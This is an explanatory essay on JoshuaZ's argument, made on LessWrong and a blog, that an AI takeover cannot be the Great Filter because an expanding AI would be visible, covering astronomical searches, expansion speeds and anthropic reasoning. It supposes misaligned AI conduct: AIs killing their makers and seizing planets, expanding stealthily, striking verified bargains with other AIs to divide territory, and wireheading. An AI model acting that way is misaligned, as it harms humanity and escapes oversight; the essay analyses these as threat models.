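# JoshuaZ on the Great Filter and unfriendly AI

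## What is the Great Filter, and where does JoshuaZ's argument come from?

The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that expands visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in the 1990s and set out the idea in his essay *The Great Filter* (1998). It interests people who study threats to human survival because some of the filter may still lie ahead, in which case something tends to stop civilisations at about humanity's stage or a little later. Artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate. In 2015 a contributor to the web forum LessWrong who writes as JoshuaZ argued in *Astronomy, space exploration and the Great Filter* that it is a poor one, because an AI that took over its makers' planet would probably keep expanding, and astronomers would notice. JoshuaZ acknowledged that other people had made this argument before.

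The idea of the filter rests on the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the many places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who saw that rough estimates predict plenty of intelligent life. JoshuaZ listed three things we should expect if civilisations were common: radio signals, direct contact and large-scale constructions. The missing constructions are the most serious problem. The standard example is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. If a good fraction of a galaxy's stars had them, the galaxy would give off far more infrared than normal. JoshuaZ cited a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no major sign of this. As far as anyone can tell, nearly all the matter and energy in the universe is unused.

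Some astronomers object that the search has barely begun, so that there is no paradox yet. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, report this objection and reply that an explosion of colonisation through the galaxy is something we would readily have detected by now. (The objection does better against radio searches, where a civilisation like ours is faint and short-lived.)

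### A product of probabilities

Hanson argued that because space near us looks dead, any given piece of dead matter must have a tiny chance of ever giving rise to expanding, lasting life. That chance is the product of the probabilities of the steps along the way, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, a star system has a chance of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ of producing a visible civilisation. Multiplying this by the number of star systems gives the expected number of such civilisations.

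Wilman and colleagues work through an example with Hanson's list of steps. It has about nine hard biological steps, plus one for a suitable star and planet and one for a civilisation not destroying itself. If each of the eleven has a probability of 1%, the probability of passing them all is 0.01¹¹, or 10⁻²². The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the expected number of expanding civilisations would be about one, which would resolve the paradox.

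The 1% has some basis. If a biological step happens by trial and error with a typical waiting time τ, the chance that it happens within a time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ), which is close to t/τ when t is much smaller than τ. Each step took 0.3 billion years on Earth, so a waiting time of 30 billion years, about twice the age of the universe, gives a chance of about 1%.

Ten of the eleven steps in this example involve no catastrophe. A series of moderately unlikely steps can make up the filter, even though the word suggests a barrier that civilisations run into. Twenty-two steps with odds of one in ten each give the same overall probability as one step with odds of 10⁻²². We can infer something about that overall probability from the empty sky, but not how it is divided among the steps.

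Readers of JoshuaZ's post disagreed about how to divide up the Filter. One commenter disliked the term because it implies a single event, and compared the history of life to climbing a long ridge within a time limit. If most climbers fail, the commenter argued, the likely reason is many moderately hard stretches, unless data show that they all fail at the same place. Another thought it much more probable that one factor of a million dominates than that twenty factors of two occur together. They did not settle the question, and one inhabited planet provides little data about where life on other planets gets stuck. JoshuaZ thought many small filters in the past were among the more plausible explanations, though the evidence for them was slim.

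### Early and late filters

Hanson asked how far along the filter humanity is. An early filter lies mostly before our present stage, for instance at the origin of life or at the appearance of eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up all animals and plants. In that case, we are here by rare luck and have already passed the hardest part. If the filter is late, and so mostly ahead of us, planets that reach our stage are fairly common, but almost none of them get any further.

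Even a small remaining share of the filter would make our prospects bad, as Hanson showed in "Beware future filters", a November 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Astronomers can see more than 10²⁰ old stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must be a factor of at least 10²⁰. If nine tenths of it, counted in powers of ten, is already behind us, the remaining tenth is still a factor of 10², which leaves humanity with less than a 1% chance of ever expanding. Hanson wrote that this could mean either that our descendants survive but reliably stop anyone from ever leaving, or that we have poor odds of surviving long enough to have the choice.

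A late filter also has to stop almost every civilisation permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Hanson's idea in 2008, and Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) illustrates his point with the fall of Rome. Europe needed about a thousand years to recover, which is a short time for a civilisation that might last millions of years. A collapse followed by a recovery is therefore not a filter. A disaster that kills nine civilisations in ten isn't enough either, because the tenth would go on to fill the galaxy.

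This is why Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could hardly be the improbable step, and later steps, including those we have not reached, would be more likely to be the improbable one. JoshuaZ applied the same reasoning to Europa and Titan, and added that finding multicellular life on Mars, which JoshuaZ considered very unlikely, would count against a further step being the filter.

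Earth's own history is harder to use in this way. Life appeared here soon after there was liquid water, and JoshuaZ gave this some weight as evidence that life starts easily. The evidence is weak because of observer selection, since only planets where every step succeeded in time have observers to look back. Hanson worked out how this affects the timings. If several steps are all hard, and we consider only planets that completed them all within the time available, the steps take roughly equal time however much they differ in difficulty.

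### Unfriendly AI

The late danger that got the most attention on LessWrong was unfriendly AI, an AI more capable than humans whose goals are incompatible with human survival or welfare. Many readers there considered it the largest existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential). The Singularity Institute, a research organisation with close ties to the forum, worked mainly on reducing this risk.

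*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), a LessWrong post by Gregory Lewis under the name Thrasymachus, puts the case in three steps: AI will soon greatly surpass humans in every domain; it will then rapidly replace humans as the dominant force on Earth; and almost all AIs, including ones whose makers meant well, will be unfriendly to human flourishing.

The first two steps rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and surpasses its makers. The third step does not require the AI to be malicious. Nobody knew how to give a machine goals that reliably include human welfare, and a sufficiently powerful machine without such goals would use the world for something else. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI told to make paperclips that turns everything it can reach into them. Hanson recommended refuges against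 most late filters, but he conceded that hostile aliens might dig people out of them. An unfriendly AI could presumably do the same, whereas plagues and wars do not hunt down survivors.

Not everyone on the forum accepted this. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which LessWrong readers were already citing in November 2011, is a long attack on the first two steps. Its author doubted that intelligence can improve itself so effectively, and thought that most AIs with simple goals would stay put. A short section treats the Fermi paradox as the only empirical evidence available short of building such an AI. It argues that there are no paperclippers in the sky, so perhaps unfriendly AI should not be the risk we worry about most.

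### Grace, Hanson and Lewis

By then the argument was a year old. Hanson wrote "Beware future filters" in response to Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis at the Australian National University. She had found that all three main ways of reasoning from one's own existence as an observer imply that late filters are bigger than one would otherwise think. Hanson took this as very bad news and looked for the cause, asking what could go wrong in the future when smaller things of the same sort had not gone wrong in the past.

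He expected many readers to answer "unfriendly AI", and relayed Grace's objection that a powerful one would leave a visible mark, so "we'd see the paperclips out there". He ruled out fast-spreading grey goo (tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch) for the same reason. His remaining candidates were slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian order that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens. He didn't find any of these likely, and still thought the filter was probably almost all in the past. Grace's post, "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters", is dated 5 November 2010, one day after Hanson's, but Hanson credits her.

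JoshuaZ very probably made the argument the following summer. The 2015 post refers to an earlier statement of it on JoshuaZ's own blog, and *The Fermi Paradox, The Great Filter, and Existential Risk*, a blog post of 5 July 2011, fits the description. It dismisses the idea that "rogue AI" is a major part of the filter, for the same reason Grace gave. The author explains in a footnote that they had thought the point might be original and came across Grace's remarks while writing. The post also names Hanson among the people who feared rogue AI as a late filter, although Hanson had ruled it out eight months earlier, so the author had evidently not seen "Beware future filters".

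The argument came up on LessWrong in November 2011, in the comments on the sceptical post about intelligence explosions. One commenter called it one of the best single arguments against risks from paperclippers and worried that the Singularity Institute had not dealt with it properly. Another pointed out that it does not depend on the contested reasoning about observers in Grace's thesis, because anybody who accepts the Great Filter can make it.

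Lewis reached the argument independently in 2012. He had read a parenthetical remark in another of Hanson's posts that the coming disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible", and it struck him that an unfriendly AI is itself an example of the expanding, lasting life that nobody sees. He recommended Grace's article as much more thorough and was surprised to find no similar discussion on LessWrong, having missed the one from the year before. The argument's usual title comes from his post, which he later put on his own website as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*.

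### Had anyone believed the opposite?

Some responses to Lewis's post were irritated. One commenter, writing as one of the Singularity Institute's circle, said that everybody there had always thought unfriendly AI made the puzzle of the filter worse, and had certainly never used it as an explanation. The commenter suspected a fallacy: the idea that AI is the filter would make AI look more threatening, so people who fear AI must believe it, and refuting it therefore refutes them.

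Another reader had praised the post for undermining the inference that, because AI is a good filter candidate and a filter explains the silence, we should raise our estimate of the danger from AI. A commenter challenged this reader to name anyone who had ever argued this. The commenter thought the inference was obviously absurd, since it would require autonomous machine civilisations everywhere to agree not to colonise the galaxy. The reader searched, found many refutations, and conceded that the search had found no proponents. Someone else suggested the futurist George Dvorsky and the Wikipedia article on the Fermi paradox, which listed "a badly programmed super-intelligence" among possible causes. The challenger dismissed these as lists that include everything.

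Bostrom would have been a better example. His 2008 article, probably the best-known popular treatment of the filter, includes artificial general intelligence in its list of candidates. This falls well short of the full inference that the challenger had asked for, but it shows that a careful writer could name AI as a possible filter without noticing the difficulty. The Singularity Institute's defenders were probably right about their own colleagues, but the refutation was still useful outside the institute.

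### The 2015 post

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a LessWrong post from August 2014, gives the reasoning in one paragraph. JoshuaZ's 2015 post is a long survey of what we could learn about the filter from telescopes. It covers nine kinds of threat, with AI placed between global warming and resource depletion. The AI passage begins by noting that a few people had raised the problem independently, and refers to Grace and to JoshuaZ's blog. This passage is the most substantial text on the subject that is certainly JoshuaZ's.

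In 2011, the blog post's author was not much worried by the Great Filter and suspected that the vast majority of it was in the past. A large part of it seemed to lie at the step from clever animals to a civilisation capable of sustained technological progress, since crows, parrots and apes are very bright but only one species ever took that step. By 2015, JoshuaZ considered future filtration likely. Astronomers had confirmed that planets are very common and had found that they began to form early in the universe's history, which made it harder to believe that humanity was among the first civilisations. Someone who thinks the filter is probably ahead has much more need to identify what it could be, and JoshuaZ was now arguing that it was not unfriendly AI, the candidate that LessWrong users feared most.

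Later writers on the forum took the point as given. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) opens by granting that unfriendly AI cannot be the filter in the normal sense, then tries to rescue the idea by invoking faster-than-light travel. The argument has had less effect among astronomers. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) reports on a paper by Michael Garrett of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, who explores advanced AI as a great filter that limits the lifetime of any technological civilisation. Garrett would have satisfied the 2012 challenger's request for a name.

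## Why would an AI that takes over be a poor Great Filter?

JoshuaZ's 2015 argument, that an AI which took over would itself become the expanding presence nobody sees, comes down to four premises:

1. An AI that takes over its makers' planet will probably try to control all the resources in its future light cone, meaning every place and time that something starting from there could reach at or below the speed of light.
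2. It will spread at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
3. Its use of matter and energy will change how stars and galaxies look from far away.
4. Astronomers see no such changes.

If AI were the main reason why civilisations at our stage get no further, many AIs would have taken over, and we should see at least some of the results. This argument assumes that such an AI would expand through space, because more matter and energy help with almost any goal, and that it could expand fast enough for us to see it. Even at 1% of the speed of light, crossing the Milky Way takes only ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

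A commenter in an older LessWrong thread illustrated the reasoning with a disaster unrelated to AI. Suppose civilisations usually end by running a physics experiment that triggers a false vacuum collapse, in which space drops to a lower energy state and destroys everything in the way. Suppose also that the collapse spreads at only one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, or about 30 kilometres per second. At that speed, it would travel from the Earth to the Sun in two months and to the nearest star in about 42,000 years. We can be fairly sure that civilisations don't usually end this way, because basic astronomy would show the damage to the stars around them. A nanotechnology accident that ruined a single planet would be much harder to notice.

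In a 2015 post, JoshuaZ discusses the same sort of event and argues that anything spreading much faster than a few hundredths of the speed of light would already have made galaxies behave oddly. Few slower versions would spare the star. The Sun is about 10,000 Earth diameters away, so a disaster that took a day to cross the Earth would reach the Sun in about 27 years. Hardly anything that keeps spreading can stay local, whether or not it is intelligent.

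### What the searches have found

The survey of 100,000 galaxies that JoshuaZ cited used images from the WISE space telescope to look for the waste heat that Dyson spheres would give off. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that the survey selected galaxies by colour, and that dust and active black holes can produce similar colours. The survey could therefore rule out only galaxies in which technology captures at least 50–80% of the starlight. It could miss civilisations that use less, but it could detect an AI that captured all the starlight in its galaxy.

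Their own search is much more sensitive. They took 129 nearby galaxies with measurements in 24 wavelength bands, modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one, and tested whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit. When they planted artificial signals in the data to check the method, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. Adding Dyson spheres did not improve the fit for any of the 129 real galaxies. Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their light.

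That last figure mostly reflects the sample size. When a perfect search of n galaxies finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the fraction of galaxies with a signal is about 3/n, a rule that *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) also uses. For 129 galaxies, the limit is 2.3%. The rule treats each galaxy as a separate trial, which overstates the evidence when the thing we are looking for spreads between galaxies. An expansion that began 100 million years ago would have changed a whole region of neighbouring galaxies, so 100,000 galaxies give us far fewer than 100,000 independent chances of detecting one.

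Searches of individual stars in the Milky Way have produced Dyson sphere candidates, but follow-up observations have weakened the case for most of them. Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars and in 2024 identified a few red dwarfs that gave off more infrared light than expected. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at candidates D and E and found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star, which explained the extra light. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked older data on nine candidates and found signs of contamination in seven, some of them marginal. The other two were D, which Webb had already explained, and I, which is now the only candidate with no sign of a background object. Even if I were a real Dyson sphere, it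 would not look much like the work of an AI that wanted the whole galaxy, because all the stars around it would still be shining normally.

### Expansion near the speed of light

Perhaps we see nothing because the expansion arrives almost as soon as its light does. If an expansion starts D light-years away and moves at a fraction b of the speed of light, its light reaches us after D years and the expansion itself after D/b years. An expansion that started 100,000 light-years away and moved at 99.9% of light speed would give us about 100 years' warning. One that started a billion light-years away and moved at 90% of light speed would give us about 110 million years.

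JoshuaZ replied that this only works at 99% of the speed of light or more, and doubted that such speeds are practical. A probe would run into the gas and dust between the stars, and it would have to brake to use anything at its destination. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing a microgram, which is large for interstellar dust, would hit with the energy of about 130 kilograms of TNT.

Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* had already argued about the engineering of near-light-speed probes in 2012. One pointed out that accelerators can give particles a Lorentz factor (the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest) of 7,500, while a probe at 99.9% of light speed needs only 22. The commenter thought braking was the only implausible part. Somebody suggested using the magnetic field around the destination planet, but a magnetic field pushes a charged object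 sideways and doesn't slow it down. Another suggestion was to carry a particle accelerator on board and fire a smaller probe backwards out of it.

The relevant speed is the frontier's average, including stops. Probes that travel at 99.9% of light speed but spend ten years building successors every 100 light-years average only 91%. An AI could avoid most of this delay by launching probes directly at distant galaxies, which a later commenter in the thread recalled from the paper *Eternity in Six Hours* is not especially hard. Averaging 99% of light speed therefore seems difficult, but it is risky to bet that something much cleverer than us could never do it.

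A simplified model shows how fast the expansion would have to be. This is an illustration only. Suppose the universe is static and expansions start at random, uniformly in space and time, all with speed bc. Let N be the expected number that started within our past light cone, which means near enough and early enough for their light to have reached us. Those that would also have arrived by now started inside a narrower cone with b³ times the volume. We therefore expect Nb³ arrivals, and N(1 − b³) expansions that we can see but that have not arrived. If they start independently of one another, the chance of seeing none, given that none has reached us, is

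exp(−N(1 − b³)).

| Speed | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.42 | 0.0002 | practically 0 |
| 0.9c | 0.76 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| 0.99c | 0.97 | 0.74 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.999c | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

For N = 10, JoshuaZ's threshold of 99% of c is about right. But if AI takeovers stopped most civilisations, N would presumably be far larger than 10. With N at a million, the AIs would have to expand at a speed within about one part in four million of c for us to have an even chance of seeing nothing.

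The model also shows that the two sides in the 2012 thread were calculating different probabilities, so both could do the sums correctly and still disagree. One commenter held that a young civilisation can only exist somewhere no expansion has reached, so we should take that as given, and an empty sky is then what we would expect if expansion is fast enough. The other side answered that colonisation would have prevented our observations just as surely as a visible wave of it would, so we also have to explain why nothing has reached us. The chance that nothing has reached us is exp(−Nb³). When we multiply this by the chance of an empty sky given that nothing has reached us, the speed cancels and leaves exp(−N). For N = 10, this is about 1 in 22,000 at any speed, because faster expansion just turns civilisations that we would have seen into civilisations that would already be here. Which probability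 we should use depends on how we ought to reason from our own existence.

*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* extends the idea to the extreme case of an AI that travels faster than light. Such an AI could fill the universe before anyone else evolved, so the only observers would be the first ones, and they would see an empty sky. JoshuaZ gave faster-than-light travel no substantial probability because all the proposed forms are very speculative and would violate causality.

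### Grabby aliens

The strongest development of the speed objection is not specific to AI. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they take over, and stop new civilisations like ours from arising inside it. One of the model's three parameters is how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation appearing rises with time, which they estimate from the number of hard steps in Earth's history. Another is how often such civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating our own date as a typical time for one to begin.

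Hanson and colleagues infer the third parameter, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no alien regions in the sky. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. If these regions grew slowly, many would look very large to us. If they grow at more than about 75% of the speed of light, somebody outside them is more likely to see none than to see one. They therefore conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand very fast. The formula above gives much the same answer. If expansions at 0.75c have filled 40% of space, N is about 1.2 and the chance of seeing none is about a half.

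This is a real correction to JoshuaZ, since 75% is much easier to believe than 99%. But although the empty sky doesn't rule out expanding AIs, they still wouldn't be the filter. In the model, each grabby civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so such civilisations are extremely rare. Something has to stop nearly all the star systems in those galaxies from producing one, and it can't be an expanding AI, because that would itself count as a grabby civilisation.

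### Stealth and quiet expansion

An AI might hide as it spreads. JoshuaZ replied that it is unlikely that every AI would prefer stealth to speed, and that several slow, stealthy AIs spreading through the same galaxy would eventually run into each other, probably violently enough for even primitive telescopes to detect.

A commenter on the post pointed out a flaw in the second reply. A superintelligence that expects to meet others could design a physical way to prove facts about its source code, or at least about how it makes decisions. If two AIs could each verify that the other would keep a bargain, they could divide the territory instead of fighting. The commenter still thought stealth highly unlikely and an early filter the best explanation. That seems right. If AIs can make binding agreements, the collision argument is much weaker, but we would still need a reason why all of them hide.

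*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, June 2026) proposes that successful expansion would be quiet even if nobody was hiding. Machines would send out small probes, archives and seed factories and use little energy at each star, because that takes few resources and is safe. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for an industry based in space. Searches for waste heat would not detect this kind of expansion.

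Ivliev doesn't use quiet expansion alone to explain the silence, though. If old civilisations of this kind were common, there should be some trace of their probes in or near the solar system. Nobody has found one, so he thinks the simplest explanation is that no such civilisation arose close enough to reach us. He puts the filter before the point where AI can run an industry in space by itself. It would also be strange for a paperclip maximiser to expand quietly, since it has no reason to leave most of the matter at each star alone.

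### Cold computing

Advanced civilisations might have no use for starlight. JoshuaZ named Jacob Cannell as one of the most vocal proponents of this idea. Ordinary computers erase information as they work, and erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which is smaller at lower temperatures. A reversible computer erases nothing and could in principle run on almost no energy. A civilisation that mainly wanted to compute would then make its machines compact and very cold, and move away from stars.

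JoshuaZ objected that this fails to explain why so much conventional matter is still unused. The post's version involved dark matter, which raised two more problems. Most dark matter does not seem to be ordinary matter, and latecomers who found it all taken would turn to the stars and planets instead. A commenter who described the model as their own replied that "dark" only meant cold and non-radiating. In this commenter's version, the aliens turn ordinary planets into shielded computers first and perhaps eject some of them into interstellar space. That deals with the dark-matter problems but does not explain why the stars are still burning. Another commenter expected any efficient civilisation to take stars apart and save the fuel for later, or at least to build Dyson spheres around them, because shining stars waste energy.

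Astronomers have some ways to test this. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by B. C. Lacki for galaxies enclosed so completely that they would radiate at only slightly above the temperature of the cosmic background. Lacki found none in a catalogue from the Planck satellite, which covers about three million galaxies for this purpose. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that even computers around a single star, using a small part of its light, would produce a large, cold halo of waste heat that telescopes could detect at far-infrared or submillimetre wavelengths. Neither method would detect almost perfectly reversible computers far from any star. Existing observations do less to exclude this objection than any of the others, but it still requires every AI to choose the same way of life.

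### AIs that stop

Some goals don't require an AI to spread through its galaxy. One commenter in 2012 gave the example of wireheading, in which an AI stimulates its own reward signal. Such an AI might take over a planet, kill its makers and never leave.

Some AIs may well turn out this way, but AI can be the filter only if nearly all of them do. That is plausible only if they share a reason to stop. Ivliev reports that Sergey Popov suggested one in 2026: civilisations will hand their big decisions to AI, and a rational AI will see no point in galactic expansion if the motive is mainly prestige or romance.

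Ivliev answers that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that stays in one place will lose everything if a disaster happens there. It should send out backups if the chance of that disaster, multiplied by the value it puts on survival, is greater than the value of the resources the backups would use, which is very small. This also applies to a wirehead that cares how long its reward lasts, but not to an AI with no interest in the future.

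The academic papers that treat AI as a possible filter are mostly about catastrophe. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, writes for intelligence analysts and uses the filter to think about which man-made risks deserve priority, with AI as a leading example. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so civilisations meet its dangers while still confined to one planet and last only about 100–200 years after they become detectable. He puts this lifespan into the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which communicating civilisations appear by how long they last. With optimistic values for the other terms, about 0.01 civilisations appear in the Milky Way each year, which leaves only one or two at any time and would explain why radio searches find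 nothing.

An AI takeover would not explain why there are no machines. Garrett describes two ways for a civilisation to end. AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war that destroys both biological and artificial life, or a superintelligence might eliminate its makers, for instance with an engineered virus. The war could be a filter, but no AI would have taken over, so JoshuaZ's argument doesn't apply. In the second case, the AI survives. Garrett says that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. At 0.01 civilisations a year, the Milky Way would have produced about 100 million civilisations in ten billion years, and one expanding machine successor would have been enough to fill it.

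## Does an empty sky mean that AI is less dangerous to us?

An empty sky means that AI is less dangerous to us if civilisations like ours are common, but it is hardly evidence of this if they are rare. AI could destroy us without being the Great Filter. A filter prevents visible civilisations from appearing, whereas an AI that killed its makers and spread through the galaxy would itself be visible. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Great Filter* conflates destruction by AI with the filter when it lists surviving the creation of artificial general intelligence among the hard steps that may still be ahead of us.

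*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* makes the opposite leap, treating the absence of AI artefacts in the sky as a reason not to worry much about AI here. One reply was that a clever arguer could make much the same case for AI being dangerous: there are at least 10²² stars in our past light cone, a decent number of them probably produced technological civilisations, and surely some of those would have kept expanding until they reached us if they could. Both arguments depend on the assumption that there were plenty of civilisations to begin with.

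### When civilisations are rare

A small example shows how much depends on that assumption. Let M be the expected number of other civilisations that reached our stage near enough and early enough for us to see what became of them. Let q be the chance that such a civilisation ends in a visible AI takeover, and suppose the rest end quietly. The chance that we see no AI is then exp(−Mq). Suppose also that we initially consider two theories equally likely, one in which AI destroys 90% of civilisations and one in which it destroys 1%.

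| M | Chance of an empty sky if AI destroys 90% | Chance if AI destroys 1% | Probability of the 90% theory after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9991 | 0.99999 | 49.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.01% |

An empty sky all but refutes the 90% theory if ten civilisations have arisen where we could see them, but it barely changes our opinion if the chance of even one such neighbour was one in a thousand.

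The example favours the optimists because it leaves out civilisations that keep control of their AI and expand, which would be just as visible as AI takeovers. If a million civilisations reached our stage and we see none of them, both outcomes must be very rare. The empty sky limits how common the two are together, but it does not help us estimate the ratio between them. Anyone who is reassured about AI because many civilisations reached our stage and none are visible therefore has to accept that something else stops nearly all of them from expanding.

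A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggested in 2011 that getting this far may be very difficult. We could then be the first civilisation in our neighbourhood, with no failed ones before us, and machine intelligence might well be humanity's biggest danger.

JoshuaZ qualified the 2015 argument in the same way. If the filter is largely in our past, the astronomical evidence about AI does not apply, because nobody was out there to build AIs for us to see. Any discovery suggesting that more of the filter is in our past therefore raises the estimated share of total existential risk that comes from AI.

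AI can make up a larger share of the total risk even if the total falls. Suppose, for illustration, that you believe in a late filter and put the risk from AI at 5% and the risk from everything else at 45%. You then learn that the origin of life was extremely unlikely. You no longer need a later catastrophe to explain the empty sky, so you cut the other risks to 10%. The empty sky also stops being evidence against AI risk, so you raise that risk to 10%. AI's share has risen from a tenth to a half, while the total has fallen from 50% to 20%. A sterile Mars, which Bostrom hoped for, would be similar good news on a much smaller scale.

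### Reasoning from our own existence

Another commenter in the 2011 thread thought that the empty sky should change our estimates of future danger "only very weakly", and gave numbers. The commenter started from four possibilities and assumed that we are not in a simulation. Intelligence might be common but invisible if, for instance, environmentalist probes enforce low visibility or interstellar gas and dust shred even slow starships.

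| Possibility | Prior | After seeing no aliens | Adding SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence arises often and destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% | about 0 |

The empty sky rules out the first row. The probabilities in the other three rows add up to 80%, so we divide each by 0.8. The probability that civilisations generally destroy themselves rises by only a quarter, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 16.

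The last column uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Suppose a universe where intelligence is common has a million times as many civilisations at our stage as one where it is rare. We multiply each of the two 5% priors by a million and leave the 70% unchanged, which reduces the "rare" case to about 0.0007%. The rest of the probability goes to the two cases in which civilisations are common but something hides or kills them.

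A commenter who shared JoshuaZ's position agreed with most of this, and added that reasoning from our own existence does suggest a lot of filtration ahead. But they said that observation suggests AI in particular is not a major part of it. This seems right. The self-destruction in the third row has to leave nothing to see, so SIA gives us a reason to worry about the future, but not about an expanding AI.

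SIA also undermines this result because, as the first commenter pointed out, it would make us very confident that we are in a simulation. The commenter said that Grace agreed. If advanced AI lets somebody simulate vast numbers of people with our experiences, then SIA favors hypotheses on which this happens, because they imply far more observers like us. We should then conclude that AI was feasible in the world outside the simulation, but draw no strong conclusions about whether the filter there is early or late, because the sky we see would only be part of the simulation.

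JoshuaZ doubted that such simulations are practical, arguing that simulating an object in detail takes at least as many resources as the object itself. A commenter with a background in computer graphics answered that a simulation needs detail only where somebody is looking. SIA makes it hard to dismiss the idea for JoshuaZ's reason, because even a small chance that simulations take few resources is multiplied by an enormous number of simulated observers. Many people take this as a reason to distrust SIA.

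The main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers that actually exist in your reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage who see an empty sky, SSA changes nothing, and the third column of the table stands. If it also contains everybody's descendants, a late filter becomes more likely, because in a universe where civilisations usually grow huge, almost all observers live later than we do. In her thesis abstract, reproduced in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), Grace allows for this dependence. She writes that SSA, unlike the other two principles she examined, gives different results for some parameters, and that at most one of the principles is correct.

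The Doomsday Argument applies SSA to birth order. About 100 billion humans have lived so far. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%, so the total is probably below 2 trillion. At present birth rates, we would reach that in about 15,000 years. JoshuaZ remarked that we cannot discount AI as a risk if we already expect a catastrophe for reasons unrelated to the Fermi paradox, and gave the Doomsday Argument as an example of such a reason. The argument limits the number of humans but doesn't identify the cause. An AI that replaced us and filled the galaxy would fit it as well as a plague would, provided the AI itself isn't in the reference class.

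SIA cancels the Doomsday Argument. If 200 billion humans ever live in one possible future and 200 trillion in another, SSA favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, because you are that much more likely to be among the first 100 billion. SIA favours the larger by the same factor, because it contains 1,000 times as many people. So nobody should add the Doomsday Argument's pessimism to the pessimism about late filters that follows from SIA. In *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson gave SSA less weight because he found it pretty implausible relative to SIA.

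### Is the filter early or late?

How much JoshuaZ's proviso matters depends on where the filter is. In 2015, JoshuaZ argued for a late filter on the grounds that planets are common, that they formed early, and that we do not orbit a red dwarf.

The Conversation's *Habitable exoplanets are bad news for humanity* draws the same conclusion from the first of these. Each newly found Earth-like planet makes a lack of places to live a less plausible explanation for the silence. Bostrom, in *Where Are They*, compares the search for a visible civilisation to billions of rolls of the dice that all fail. More planets mean more rolls, so each roll must be less likely to succeed. But this adds perhaps one or two powers of ten to a filter of about 22, and we have no reason to assign that increase to the future rather than to the origin of life. The argument from early planet formation has a similar weakness.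 Early planets give other species a head start of several billion years, but this matters only if the biological steps are easy enough for any species to use it.

Red dwarfs outnumber stars like the Sun by about ten to one and live far longer. If a planet has to complete n hard steps to produce a civilisation, its chance of finishing them within a time T grows roughly as Tⁿ. Life on Earth has had about 4.5 billion years, while planets around the oldest red dwarfs may have had 10 billion. With six hard steps, the extra time makes a civilisation about 120 times more likely, so nearly all civilisations should orbit red dwarfs. Ours does not, so JoshuaZ concluded that a long series of hard steps is probably not the reason we see no others.

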